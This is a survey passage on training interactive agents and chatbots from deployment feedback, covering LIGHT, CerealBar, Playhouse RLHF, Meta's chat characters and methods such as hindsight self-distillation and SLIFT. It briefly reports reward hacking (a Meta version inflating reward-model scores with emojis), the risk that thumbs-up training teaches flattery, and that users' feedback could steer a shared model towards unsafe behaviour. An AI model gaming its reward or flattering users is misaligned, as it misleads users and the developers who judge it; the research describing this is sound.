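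Step 3 is usually the hardest, because a recording does not show what the agent should have done. Four projects from 2020 to 2023 each dealt with this differently. Their models are small by current standards, so their success rates are out of date, but they tested the loop with real people, whose behaviour caused many of the difficulties.

### A fantasy game with unpaid players

In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues ran rounds of play, retraining and redeployment in LIGHT, a free online role-playing game. The group included Szlam, who had proposed the Minecraft assistant, and Weston, who had developed forward prediction.

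In each episode, the player and a model receive characters and a location in a medieval fantasy world, then exchange six lines each. The model picks its lines from a list that the researchers had checked for offensive language. A second model awards the player stars for acting, based on how highly it ranks the player's line among thousands of alternatives. After the episode, the player can move to a new location, wait for a new character to arrive, play someone else or quit.

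The researchers trained only on the human side of each dialogue, so they didn't have to judge the model's lines. The self-feeding chatbot similarly learned from users' messages, but only when the users were satisfied. The researchers dropped that requirement because they assumed that an engaged player says something sensible even after a silly remark from the model. To check this, they trained one model on the players' lines and another on the model's lines. The first picked a player's actual next line out of 20 candidates 86.05% of the time, and the second 73.96%.

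The table shows the same measure of accuracy over three rounds. The first column of results is for conversations from the game, and the other two are for conversations that the researchers paid people to write.

| Training data | Game | Paid writers, familiar locations | Paid writers, new locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: 111,000 lines by paid writers | 81.61% | 87.12% | 82.43% |
| Round 2: 50,982 players' lines added | 84.60% | 87.65% | 82.70% |
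| Round 3: 180,010 more players' lines added | 87.63% | 87.72% | 83.48% |

Accuracy rose by six points on conversations from the game but by about one point or less on the others. Much of what the model learned was therefore how players in particular talk. Compared with paid writers, players used "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "stab" 8.5 times as often, and they wrote less about farms and harvests. With equal amounts of training data, training on players' lines gave 83.59% accuracy on the game's conversations, compared with 80.63% for paid writers' lines.

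By the time the researchers froze the dataset, 13,188 people had played. The players were unpaid, but the researchers bought advertisements to attract them, which cost about one fifth as much per line as paid writing. Each line from the players was also more useful, so reaching 80.63% with paid writing cost more than eight times as much.

Careless players did little harm. When Shuster and colleagues removed the episodes with the lowest acting scores, accuracy fell slightly, from 87.06% to 86.69%.

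### Whether players stay

Unpaid players can leave whenever they like, so how often they keep playing gives developers another measure of quality. Shuster and colleagues recorded the continue rate, the share of episodes after which the player started another. They assigned different models to players at random and compared the rates, which ranged from about 68% to 75%.

| Change | Effect on the continue rate, in percentage points |
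|---|---|
| Adding players' lines from the first round to the training data | +1.3 (± 0.7) |
| Training the model not to repeat recent lines | +2.6 (± 1.3) |
| Adjusting how specific its lines are | +2.5 (± 1.1) |
| Using a model with 622 million parameters instead of 90 million | −3.2 (± 0.7) |
| Offering several options after an episode instead of one | +3.3 (± 1.6) |

Learning from players had the smallest effect in the table, although it used data from only one round. The end-of-episode menu had a larger effect without any change to the model. An agent's engagement figures can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to what it has learned.

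The larger model's result was surprising because it made fewer mistakes. Paid workers who talked to both models flagged the larger one less often for contradicting itself (3.0% of its lines, compared with 3.9% for the smaller model), mixing up characters or places (5.3%, compared with 9.1%) and going off topic (6.0%, compared with 8.4%). But they flagged it more than twice as often for being repetitive or boring (5.3%, compared with 2.1%). They gave the two models almost identical overall ratings, at 3.69 and 3.67. The workers had agreed to finish the conversation even if it bored them, whereas players could leave.

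The continue rate is a sensible measure for a game, whose purpose is to entertain. It works less well for an assistant, since a user may leave when the job is done or stay because the assistant keeps getting it wrong.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) uses engagement for training as well as measurement. One of its rules labels a chatbot's message as good if the person replies, and another does so if the reply reaches a certain length. These labels are available for every message and nobody has to write them, but they are crude, because people may write long replies to complain. Other versions of the rules also require the reply to have a positive tone.

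### Asking people which part failed

What a player says to a LIGHT character is itself an example of good dialogue, but a command to a building assistant, such as "dig a moat around the fort", doesn't include the logical form that the parser should have produced. If the assistant digs in the wrong place, the fault could also lie with its vision. Sun and colleagues' successor to CraftAssist kept the separate parser and memory but added a trained vision model, and they had people identify which component was at fault.

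They paid online workers, who did not know how the assistant worked internally, to give it commands. After each command, the workers answered simple questions, one at a time, about whether the assistant had done the task, understood the command and recognised the right objects. To help them judge whether it had understood, the screen showed how the assistant had interpreted the command.

If a worker reported a misunderstanding, the system passed the command to other workers, who built the correct logical form by answering one to three questions about each part. The system sent vision errors to workers who marked the right object in a copy of the scene. It then retrained the faulty component on the new labels and released it, with no engineer involved. Sun and colleagues ran 22 rounds but released no new parsers during the first five.

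The workers gave 18,163 distinct, valid commands. They blamed the assistant's understanding in 2,559 cases, and other workers had labelled 2,403 of these by the end. The parser had misread the command in 2,138 (89%) of those labelled cases. But the labels showed 4,944 misreadings in total, so the workers had reported only about 43% of them.

Sun and colleagues had planned to label only the failures, to avoid paying for labels on commands that the parser already understood. However, training on failures alone led to what they call "feedback effects", which they do not describe in detail. A likely cause is that failures are a distorted sample of what people ask for, so the parser gets worse at commands it used to handle. The researchers switched to labelling every distinct command and retraining on all of them. This solved the problem but gave up the saving, and the workers' error reports no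 longer determined what the parser learned.

Retraining also made the parser and the vision model worse on the original test data, even as they improved steadily on new commands. The original data came mostly from people imagining commands without an assistant to use, and from shapes generated by a script. Fine-tuning the updated models on the original training data brought them almost back to their old level, but made their gains on new commands somewhat smaller. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the old data, which may contain the agent's only examples of rare requests that nobody made in recent rounds.

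Four changes to the workers' interface and pay raised the number of parser errors found per dollar to 3.5 times the original figure. The researchers halved the instructions, made workers answer the questions about errors before continuing, redesigned the chat window to look familiar, and replaced part of the fixed pay with bonuses. The second change, which also added messages about what the assistant was doing, helped most, raising the figure from 1.1 to 2.5 times the original. People playing for fun probably would not accept compulsory questions after every command, as paid workers do.

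### Approval and disapproval in real time

Pressing a button takes less effort than diagnosing an error. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2023) uses button feedback in CerealBar, a game in which two partners collect sets of matching cards in a 3D landscape. A person leads by typing instructions, such as which card to pick up next. The agent follows them by moving forward or backward, turning left or right, and stopping when it considers the instruction complete. While the agent moves, the leader can press a button to signal approval or disapproval. The leader can also cancel an instruction that is going badly, which counts as disapproval.

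Suhr and Artzi first match each press to an action. They subtract 0.2 seconds from the time of the press to allow for the leader's reaction, then assign the press to the action under way at the corrected time. Suppose the agent starts turning left at 0 seconds and starts walking forward at 1.0 seconds, and the leader approves at 1.1 seconds. The corrected time is 0.9 seconds, so the approval goes to the turn. If an action receives several presses, the majority decides whether its reward is +1 or −1, and a tie gives no reward.

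This left 37% of actions without a reward. Leaders often wait to see where the agent is heading before they react, so an action without a reward takes the reward of the next action that has one, up to eight actions later. Disapproval of a stop is not carried back this way, because stopping too early does not make the earlier steps wrong. After this step, 82% of actions had a reward. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, about 7% of the rewards were wrong, no more than before this step.

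The learning method is a contextual bandit, which judges each action by its own immediate reward and ignores its effect on later actions. This needs less data than methods that try to plan ahead. For an instruction x, a view of the world o and an action a with reward r, training changes the policy's weights in proportion to

c × r × ∇ log π(a | x, o).

Here π(a | x, o) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. A reward of +1 therefore makes the action more likely in similar situations, and −1 makes it less likely. The factor c is

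c = min(1, probability now ÷ probability when the agent took the action).

If the agent took an action when its probability was 0.4, and training has since reduced this to 0.1, then c is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the example gets a quarter of the weight it would otherwise have. Without this factor, training would push hardest against actions that had already become very unlikely, because the slope of the logarithm grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

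The first agent learned from 8,790 instructions in games between two people. After each round, Suhr and Artzi retrained it from scratch on all the data collected so far. Over 11 rounds, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. This took 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost $15,944.

Part of the gain came from the leaders, who learned how to talk to the agent. To measure this, the researchers deployed the first and last agents side by side at the end, without telling leaders which one they had. The first agent now succeeded 70.4% of the time, 3.7 points more than at the start, although it had not changed. The last agent succeeded 83.6% of the time. The agent's learning therefore accounted for about 13 points of the total improvement, and the leaders' adaptation for the other 3.7, or roughly a fifth.

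A shorter experiment compared versions of the method. Ignoring disapproval reduced fourth-round accuracy from 81.0% to 76.8%. Replacing the button feedback with demonstrations from an equal number of games between two people gave about the same accuracy. An agent that started with only a quarter of the original training data improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but people rated just 2% of their first-round games with it positively. The players came from a pool of 108 workers and earned an average of $21.85 an hour, which gave them a reason to continue. Volunteers might have quit before the agent had learned enough to be worth playing with.

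*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), a later project with Artzi, removed the feedback buttons. Paid players described several of ten abstract figures, and a model had to select them. After each round, a copy of the original model classified each selection as good or bad based on the player's next message, such as "great!" or "try again". The share of successful games rose from 31% to 82% in six rounds. When the researchers redeployed the first model at the end, it succeeded in 33% of games, so players' adaptation explains very little of the gain.

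Disapproval did not help in this game, and the model learned best from approved selections alone. The number of possible actions may explain the difference from CerealBar, since ruling out one of five movements leaves only four, while ruling out one selection of figures leaves hundreds. The model also became a specialist, and Chen and colleagues think its other abilities probably declined.

### Marking moments of progress

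Button presses during play can be hurried and badly timed. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had people judge recordings afterwards instead. Their agents acted in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house in which one player sets tasks or asks questions and another carries them out. The researchers had already trained an agent to imitate human players, and they recorded people playing with it. Annotators then watched the videos and marked each moment when the agent made clear progress or a clear mistake. If the task was to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, picking up the roll earned a positive mark and dropping it on the floor earned a negative one.

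A common way to learn from human judgement is to show people two attempts and ask which is better. That works poorly when two players have asked for different things in different rooms. Abramson and colleagues therefore compared different moments of the same episode. They trained a network to give each moment a number U for how well things are going, using

probability that the later moment is better = σ(U(later) − U(earlier)),

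where σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. If there are only positive marks between two moments, training raises this probability, and if there are only negative marks, training lowers it. Pairs with both kinds of mark between them are left out of training.

The reward for each step is the change in U. In an invented example, U is 0.2 before the agent picks up the roll, 0.9 while it holds the roll and 0.1 after it drops the roll. Picking it up earns +0.7 and dropping it earns −0.8. The agent therefore gets a reward for every step, even in new episodes that nobody has marked.

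The agent still needs someone to give it tasks while it practises. The researchers placed it in the same room as in a recorded episode and replayed what the human task-setter had said and done, leaving the agent free to act differently. A recording cannot react to the agent, so the agent's questions go unanswered and it cannot learn to clarify instructions this way.

After this training, the agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions, about 93% of human players' success rate in the same role. Another agent, trained on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, did well on those tasks but poorly with people, whose requests were much more varied. This supports learning rewards from human judgement, but annotators had to make 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes to provide that judgement.

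The marks may also make the agent short-sighted. Annotators tend to judge what they can see at that moment, so the agent may avoid a necessary step that looks like a setback, such as taking apart a badly built tower before rebuilding it.

Most of these results come from a single round. Abramson and colleagues tested repeated rounds only on requests to build a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, retrained it, and collected another 66,000 with the new version. Each round produced a better agent, and the one from the second round scored higher than people did on this kind of task.

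### Common requests and rare ones

The tower experiment shows how differently the loop can work for common and rare requests in long-tailed tasks. People specified different objects and locations for their towers, but no rare request will ever produce 121,000 episodes. An average success rate can hide this difference. In the invented log of 1,000 requests, a gain of 20 points on the five commands that made up 65% of the traffic would raise the overall success rate by 13 points, even if the agent had learned nothing about the other 220 commands.

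People can make rare requests even rarer by adapting to what the agent does well. Over the 11 rounds of CerealBar, the share of instructions that named a single card rose from 81.5% to 88.7%, while the share that named several fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Leaders also mentioned landmarks such as trees and ponds less often. Suhr and Artzi suggest that instructions about several cards were harder and that mistakes with them took more work to undo. If people stop making requests that an agent handles badly, the agent gets fewer examples of them and has less chance to improve.

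Sun and colleagues instead encouraged variety. They counted repeated commands only once, so "build a house" carried no more weight than a command only one worker had thought of. They also paid workers bonuses for commands unlike any given before. The original parser did worse and worse as new commands arrived, which suggests that the commands were becoming more unusual, and the retrained parsers continued to outperform it. This is the best evidence among the four projects that the loop can help with unfamiliar requests. But the workers chose from a list of things the assistant could do, so the requests had new wording and details but weren't new types of task. The researchers also had to pay for the variety, and an ordinary game would need another way to encourage it.

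### The loop in commercial products

The chat characters that Nie and colleagues describe are the closest successor to LIGHT, and Weston worked on both. Meta developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025 and released eight of them after the public launch. It tested each of those eight for a week by giving the new version to some users and an existing version to others. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did.

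LIGHT's players supplied the training examples, whereas Meta's users mainly supplied conversations for which trained annotators compared possible replies and rewrote bad ones. A reward model learned from the annotators' choices. Nie and colleagues also experimented with users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes, and found that these were too easily misread to serve directly as rewards. People often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the answer that followed. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups would learn to give long answers instead of asking questions. People also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when messages are full of thanks and good wishes, so the model would also learn to flatter.

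Optimising for annotators' preferences could also go wrong. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, far more than usual, but in only 43.7% on conversations from inside the company. With real users, the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. Version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model, partly by using many more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

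They also try to keep common conversations from dominating the training data. No character, however popular, may supply more than 3% of it, and software removes near-duplicate conversations. When they selected the conversations with the lowest average reward, role-play and romantic chats appeared four times as often as they should have, because long conversations score lower whatever their quality. Sun and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained only on failures. Selecting conversations in which the model's possible replies varied widely in quality worked better.

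Developers can also revise an agent in rounds without changing its weights. *TactiNavi* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coach that Tencent runs inside a commercial open-world game. Players ask it, for example, which characters to take into battle. It answers with a language model that draws on written strategies, each with conditions for its use. The developers revise these strategies and the rules that check them.

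When a player complains, the system tries to trace the complaint to its cause. It finds the answer that the player means, which may be several turns back, and splits it into separate claims. It then checks each claim against the game's records at the time. If a claim was wrong, the system looks for the first stage that went wrong, such as a flawed strategy or outdated information about the player's characters. Experts judged 48 complaints and found 36 of them justified. When the system judged an answer wrong, it was right 86.4% of the time, but it confirmed only 52.8% of the justified complaints. When a complaint came late, it identified the right earlier answer only 26.7% of the time. Much like Sun and colleagues' workers, the system was usually right when it reported an error but missed many errors.

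The developers' revisions achieved very little. Liu and colleagues replayed three successive versions of the coach on the same 360 turns of conversation, and the last was only 0.6 points more accurate than the first, which is within the margin of error. Of the 15 revisions Tencent released in between, 13 had no effect beyond chance. One raised accuracy by 25.0 points on the questions it was meant for but lowered it by 20.8 points on others it affected. Only one revision passed all the checks.

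A language model can give different answers to the same question. When the researchers reran an unchanged coach on questions it had got wrong, 38.4% of the new answers were right. A developer who tests a revision only on the cases that players complained about will therefore see many of them answered correctly even if the revision does nothing. The study covered only six days of use, and a copy of the coach's own language model did most of the marking, but comparing a revision with an unchanged system takes little work and would be useful in any deployment round.

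Other recent projects try to train models with less help from people. *Nemobot Games* (2026) describes a platform that trains a language model on the results of its games against human players, who only have to play. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) removed people entirely by having language models play word games with each other while a program kept score. Training a model to imitate successful games improved its play in the same games but weakened other skills, while reinforcement learning improved the model more evenly. Such games can supply unlimited practice, but only in tasks that a program can score, and a model cannot learn from them what a particular person wants.

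*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) addresses the situation that most resembles the long tail. It presents a test for office and research assistants in which the user comments once on each finished task and then moves on. Its method saves a copy of the files and tools as they were when the task began. When idle, the agent uses that copy to attempt the task again several times and learns from those attempts. This could let it learn more from a request that nobody will repeat, if the user's single comment contains enough information to judge the new attempts.

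## Training language models on users' follow-up messages

Most of the projects in the previous section paid people to play, label or comment, but users of public chatbots react to answers without being paid, by typing their next message. Researchers describe each exchange as the conversation so far (x), the model's response (y) and the user's next message (o). In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), the user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer (x). The model responds "YES, water is wet" (y), and the user replies "I said YES or NO only" (o).

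### What the next message contains

Much of this research uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' follow-up messages, meaning every message after the first in a conversation. About 55% were new requests. Another 36% retried an earlier request with added feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, while 7% repeated the request with nothing new. Only 2% expressed praise or satisfaction.

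Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, counted more strictly and found that 82% of follow-up messages contained no explicit opinion of the previous answer. About 17% were negative and 1% positive. The counts differ mainly because Jin and colleagues counted any refinement of the request as feedback.

The follow-up message o contains no numerical reward and does not mark which words of the response y caused a problem. Most messages do not judge y. Even a clearly negative message can be misleading, because some users complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. Forward prediction avoids these problems by training a model to predict o, whereas the methods in this section use o to work out how y should change.

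### Learning in hindsight

A language model can often improve its answer once it has read the user's complaint, but this improvement ends with the conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues make it permanent through hindsight self-distillation. Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities, and here both are the same model, with and without o in its input. The method adapts the one that Hübotter and colleagues used for error messages in programming:

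1. Add o to the model's input, introduced as a future message from the user that should guide the answer.
2. Run the model over the existing response y without generating anything new, and record the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position.
3. Do the same without o.
4. Adjust the weights so that the probabilities without o move towards those with o.

After training, the model should give the better answer without having to see the complaint first. The quantity that training reduces is

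loss = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₍before i₎) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₍before i₎) ).

Here π(· | …) gives the probabilities of the next token, and y₍before i₎ is the part of the response before position i. The bar means that each update treats the probabilities given o as a fixed target. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p ÷ q). It measures how far the probabilities p are from the target probabilities q and is zero when they are equal.

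The example below uses the first two tokens of the response about water, "YES" and the comma. Its probabilities are invented, and each position has only two options.

| Position | Option | Without o | With o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "YES" (the model's choice) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1 | "NO" | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Comma (the model's choice) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 2 | End of the answer | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The first position contributes 0.8 log(0.80/0.84) + 0.2 log(0.20/0.16), or about 0.006, to the loss. The second contributes 0.6 log(0.60/0.05) + 0.4 log(0.40/0.95), or about 1.14. Training therefore hardly changes the choice of "YES" but makes the model much more likely to stop after it.

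In their experiments, the researchers used an estimate that requires less computation and uses only the tokens in y. Like Hübotter and colleagues, they credited each token with the log ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.05 for "YES" and −2.48 for the comma. If the model wrote y itself, this estimate gives the same update on average as the full loss.

Users' follow-up messages don't have to be sorted first. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative credit. When a user followed an email draft with an arithmetic question, the credit was close to zero throughout. Changes of subject sometimes produced slightly positive credit, as if they indicated mild approval.

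Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, this training maximises a hidden reward that represents what the user wants. One assumption is that the model given the follow-up message o behaves like a Bayesian observer, favouring answers that make the message more likely. This causes a problem when the message is a complaint. A user is much more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a wordy answer than after a plain "YES", so a Bayesian observer would infer that the answer had been wordy, and training towards that inference would reinforce the mistake. The method works only if the model treats the message as guidance for a better answer, which is how the prompt presents it.

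### Gains and a conflicting result

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat in which users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. The subset is about 3% of WildChat and gave them 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 follow-up messages. The table shows results for two of the models. The last column shows results from training on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead.

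| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-8B after random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
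| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The other two models, from the Olmo family, gained at most 1.8 points on any test. The improvements are small, apart from the 4B model's jump on AlpacaEval, but the conversations came without labels, and even random ones did little harm.

The main baseline, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses, cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9 and its IFEval score to 73.2. The responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in over half of the conversations, so the model was copying many answers that people disliked. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not compare their method with rewriting or reward models.

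Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) later got the opposite result in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They trained Qwen3-8B with the same method on 15,000 messages from WildFB, the dataset that Peng and colleagues built from WildChat, and the model's scores fell by roughly two to three points on all four tests. The two studies selected their conversations differently, which may explain the disagreement. It is therefore too early to say that hindsight self-distillation reliably improves a model.

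*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) trains agents with a similar method, using the observed consequence of an action in place of the user's message.

### Training on rewritten answers

An older approach uses feedback to write a better answer and then trains on that answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A language model produced 20 revisions of each summary, and the researchers kept the one whose meaning was closest to the comment and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions they kept. Evaluators preferred this model's summaries to those the Reddit users had written for their own posts 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a version trained on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, this difference could be due to chance.

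In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, the group (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) expanded the experiment to 5,000 comments from hired annotators. Choosing the revision closest to the comment now worked no better than choosing at random, perhaps because the comments came from many people with different writing styles. Asking a language model whether each revision followed the comment worked slightly better.

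Only the largest models of the time could use feedback. When told to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest version did so 8.2% of the time.

Jin and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and feedback that nobody had asked for. They took WildChat messages in which users had tried again with feedback, and had the model revise its answer in the light of each message. A reward model trained on annotators' preferences then discarded revisions that it scored below the original answer. The researchers trained on the remaining pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which reduces

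loss = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x, p) ÷ π₀(y⁺ | x, p)) − log (π(y | x, p) ÷ π₀(y | x, p)) ] ).

Here y⁺ is the revision, y is the original answer and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The number β controls how strongly each pair counts, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the revision becomes more likely relative to the original. The extra input p is a short description of the user that a language model writes from their earlier conversations.

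The first column of results below shows how often a language model, taking the user's history into account, judged the answer better than ChatGPT's original. The other two columns show scores on standard tests.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| On new answers written without the user's message | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
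| On answers revised with the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Less than half of the improvement depended on what users had written. Their messages added 5.7 points on real users' conversations and about one point or less on the standard tests. The filtering mattered much more, since the total gain fell to about three points without it. Much of the useful information therefore seems to have come from the reward model and, through it, from annotators.

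The study may underestimate how useful the messages are, for two reasons. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, so a user's complaint might not fit the answer being revised. The judge may also have missed some improvements, since Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that language-model judges often fail to prefer the revision that fixed what the user complained about.

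In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, simulated users pointed to the faulty step in a solution without correcting it. Training on the resulting revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### Turning messages into labels and scores

A simpler option is to reduce each message to a label, as Chen and colleagues did in their game with abstract figures. Players express approval and complaints in a narrow range of language, so the original model could recognise them even though it played the game badly. When it labelled a selection as good, the player had been satisfied or neutral over 90% of the time.

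The label leaves out the rest of the message, so "no, the one facing left" is recorded only as "bad". Chen and colleagues suggest future versions could extract a written explanation instead of a number.

Peng and colleagues went a step further and trained a reward model, which can also score answers that no user has commented on. A language model sorted WildChat messages into five levels of satisfaction. The researchers dropped most of the neutral ones and kept about 186,000 examples with four labels: rejection of the answer (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement such as a relevant follow-up question (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model learns to estimate the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

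R = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3).

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This method, ordinal regression, uses the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

The researchers found only 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, but these misleading complaints had a large effect. Correcting their labels raised the share of test cases in which the reward model scored a refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. The corrections also had a drawback. On harmless requests, the model scored the helpful answer higher 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

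Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 prompts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt during training and learned from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 55.7 to 63.5, compared with 57.7 using a conventional reward model. When the researchers collected and scored all the answers before training, the average over six tests barely changed. Like the chat characters that Nie and colleagues trained, the model learned more from its latest answers than from older ones.

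### How far a change should reach

Suppose a user replies "shorter, please" to a draft email. The message might apply only to this email, to everything the user asks for, or to all users who request an email. This ambiguity doesn't matter for revising the draft, but it matters for training, because training on the message changes how the model answers other requests, including other people's if they share the model.

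A lot of feedback does not apply to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a language model to classify whether pieces of real feedback should apply to all future users with the same question, and it classified 47.9% as feedback that should. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications.

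Users' preferences also conflict. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36.0% preferred concise answers, 49.9% preferred long and informative ones, and the rest showed no clear preference. A model that treated "shorter, please" as a general rule would go against the preferences of about half of these users.

### Separating repairs from preferences

Li and colleagues tried to limit each change to the situations it fits. Their system, SLIFT, splits a follow-up message into separate points and asks of each whether every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it:

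- If so, the point is a "Fix". Correcting a factual error is one example, and "shorter, please" is another if the original request set a length limit.
- If the point is compatible with the request but optional, it is a "Spec". Asking for an explanation that uses a kitchen analogy belongs here, and so does "shorter, please" if the request did not mention length.
- If the point is unclear, contradicts the request or starts a new task, it is a "Null", and the system does not train on it.

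In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null, so only about a fifth of what users asked for changed how the model answers by default. A separate language model agreed with about 84% of a sample of these classifications.

SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, on the same underlying model. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fix points through hindsight self-distillation. A second loss term, with half the weight of the first, keeps its probabilities close to those of the original model. The second, the Specialist, learns from the Spec points. It reads a request and the Generalist's answer, then leaves the answer alone or writes a short instruction for improving it, which the Generalist carries out.

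The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on real conversations. The last column is the share of answers that Peng and colleagues' reward model scored higher than the logged answers.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MMLU-Pro | Scored above logged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 77.4% |
| DPO on rewritten answers | 82.0 | 43.8 | 61.9 | 77.1% |
| Hindsight self-distillation on whole messages | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 | 75.7% |
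| SLIFT, Generalist only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 77.5% |
| SLIFT, both adapters | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 | 78.8% |

SLIFT improved instruction following and general answers, as intended, and barely changed knowledge and reasoning. The Specialist rarely intervened. With a second model, Ministral3-14B, the Specialist's instructions changed 13% of answers on IFEval, 12% on AlpacaEval and none of the 12,032 on MMLU-Pro.

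The Specialist needed to learn when not to intervene. When the researchers trained it only on examples that needed a change, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell to 72.2, ten points below the untrained model. The evidence for keeping Fix and Spec points apart is weaker. Compared with training on Fix points alone, training the Generalist on both lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 84.4 to 82.9 but raised Ministral3-14B's slightly, from 67.3 to 67.6.

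These benchmarks measure unwanted change only indirectly. A more direct test would be to train a model on requests for shorter emails and then check whether its recipes and code explanations also get shorter. Li and colleagues mention an earlier method, C3PO, that learns where a rule should apply, but someone has to state the rule in advance.

### Personal and shared models

SLIFT deals with differences between tasks but not between people. When it prepares the Specialist's training examples, it drops any refinement that would require assuming a preference not evident from the request. A user who always wants short answers would still have to ask for them each time.

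One solution is to train a separate model for each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested hindsight self-distillation on simulated users with fixed preferences, including one who liked concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. A second model simulating that user chose the trained model's summaries over the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. The trained model did as well as or better than the original model with the preferences written into its input. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted.

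A model would probably learn more slowly from real users than from these simulated ones, who commented on the style of every answer and on nothing else. In Li and colleagues' comparison of two training sets, the first comment on a task was specific and relevant enough to act on in 97.0% of cases for simulated users and 50.4% for real users.

The alternative is to use one set of weights for everyone and give the model a description of each user. Jin and colleagues found that including the description when the trained model answered raised its personalisation score from 54.6% to 62.5% and lowered its instruction-following score by one point. The same kind of description raised the untrained model's personalisation score by only 1.6 points, so the model had to learn how to use it. A user can in principle read the description and correct it.

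A shared model also learns from many more people. With about the same amount of data, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10. Peng and colleagues likewise trained better reward models when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users. But one person's harmful feedback can also change a shared model's behaviour for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

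### Rare requests

None of these studies reports results for rare requests separately, but there is evidence on whether lessons carry over from one kind of task to another. In Jin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 26.3% to 33.1%, although all the feedback was about mathematics. Li and colleagues found that improvements depended on which tasks the training conversations covered. Their conversations contained few questions like those in MMLU-Pro, and scores on that test did not improve.

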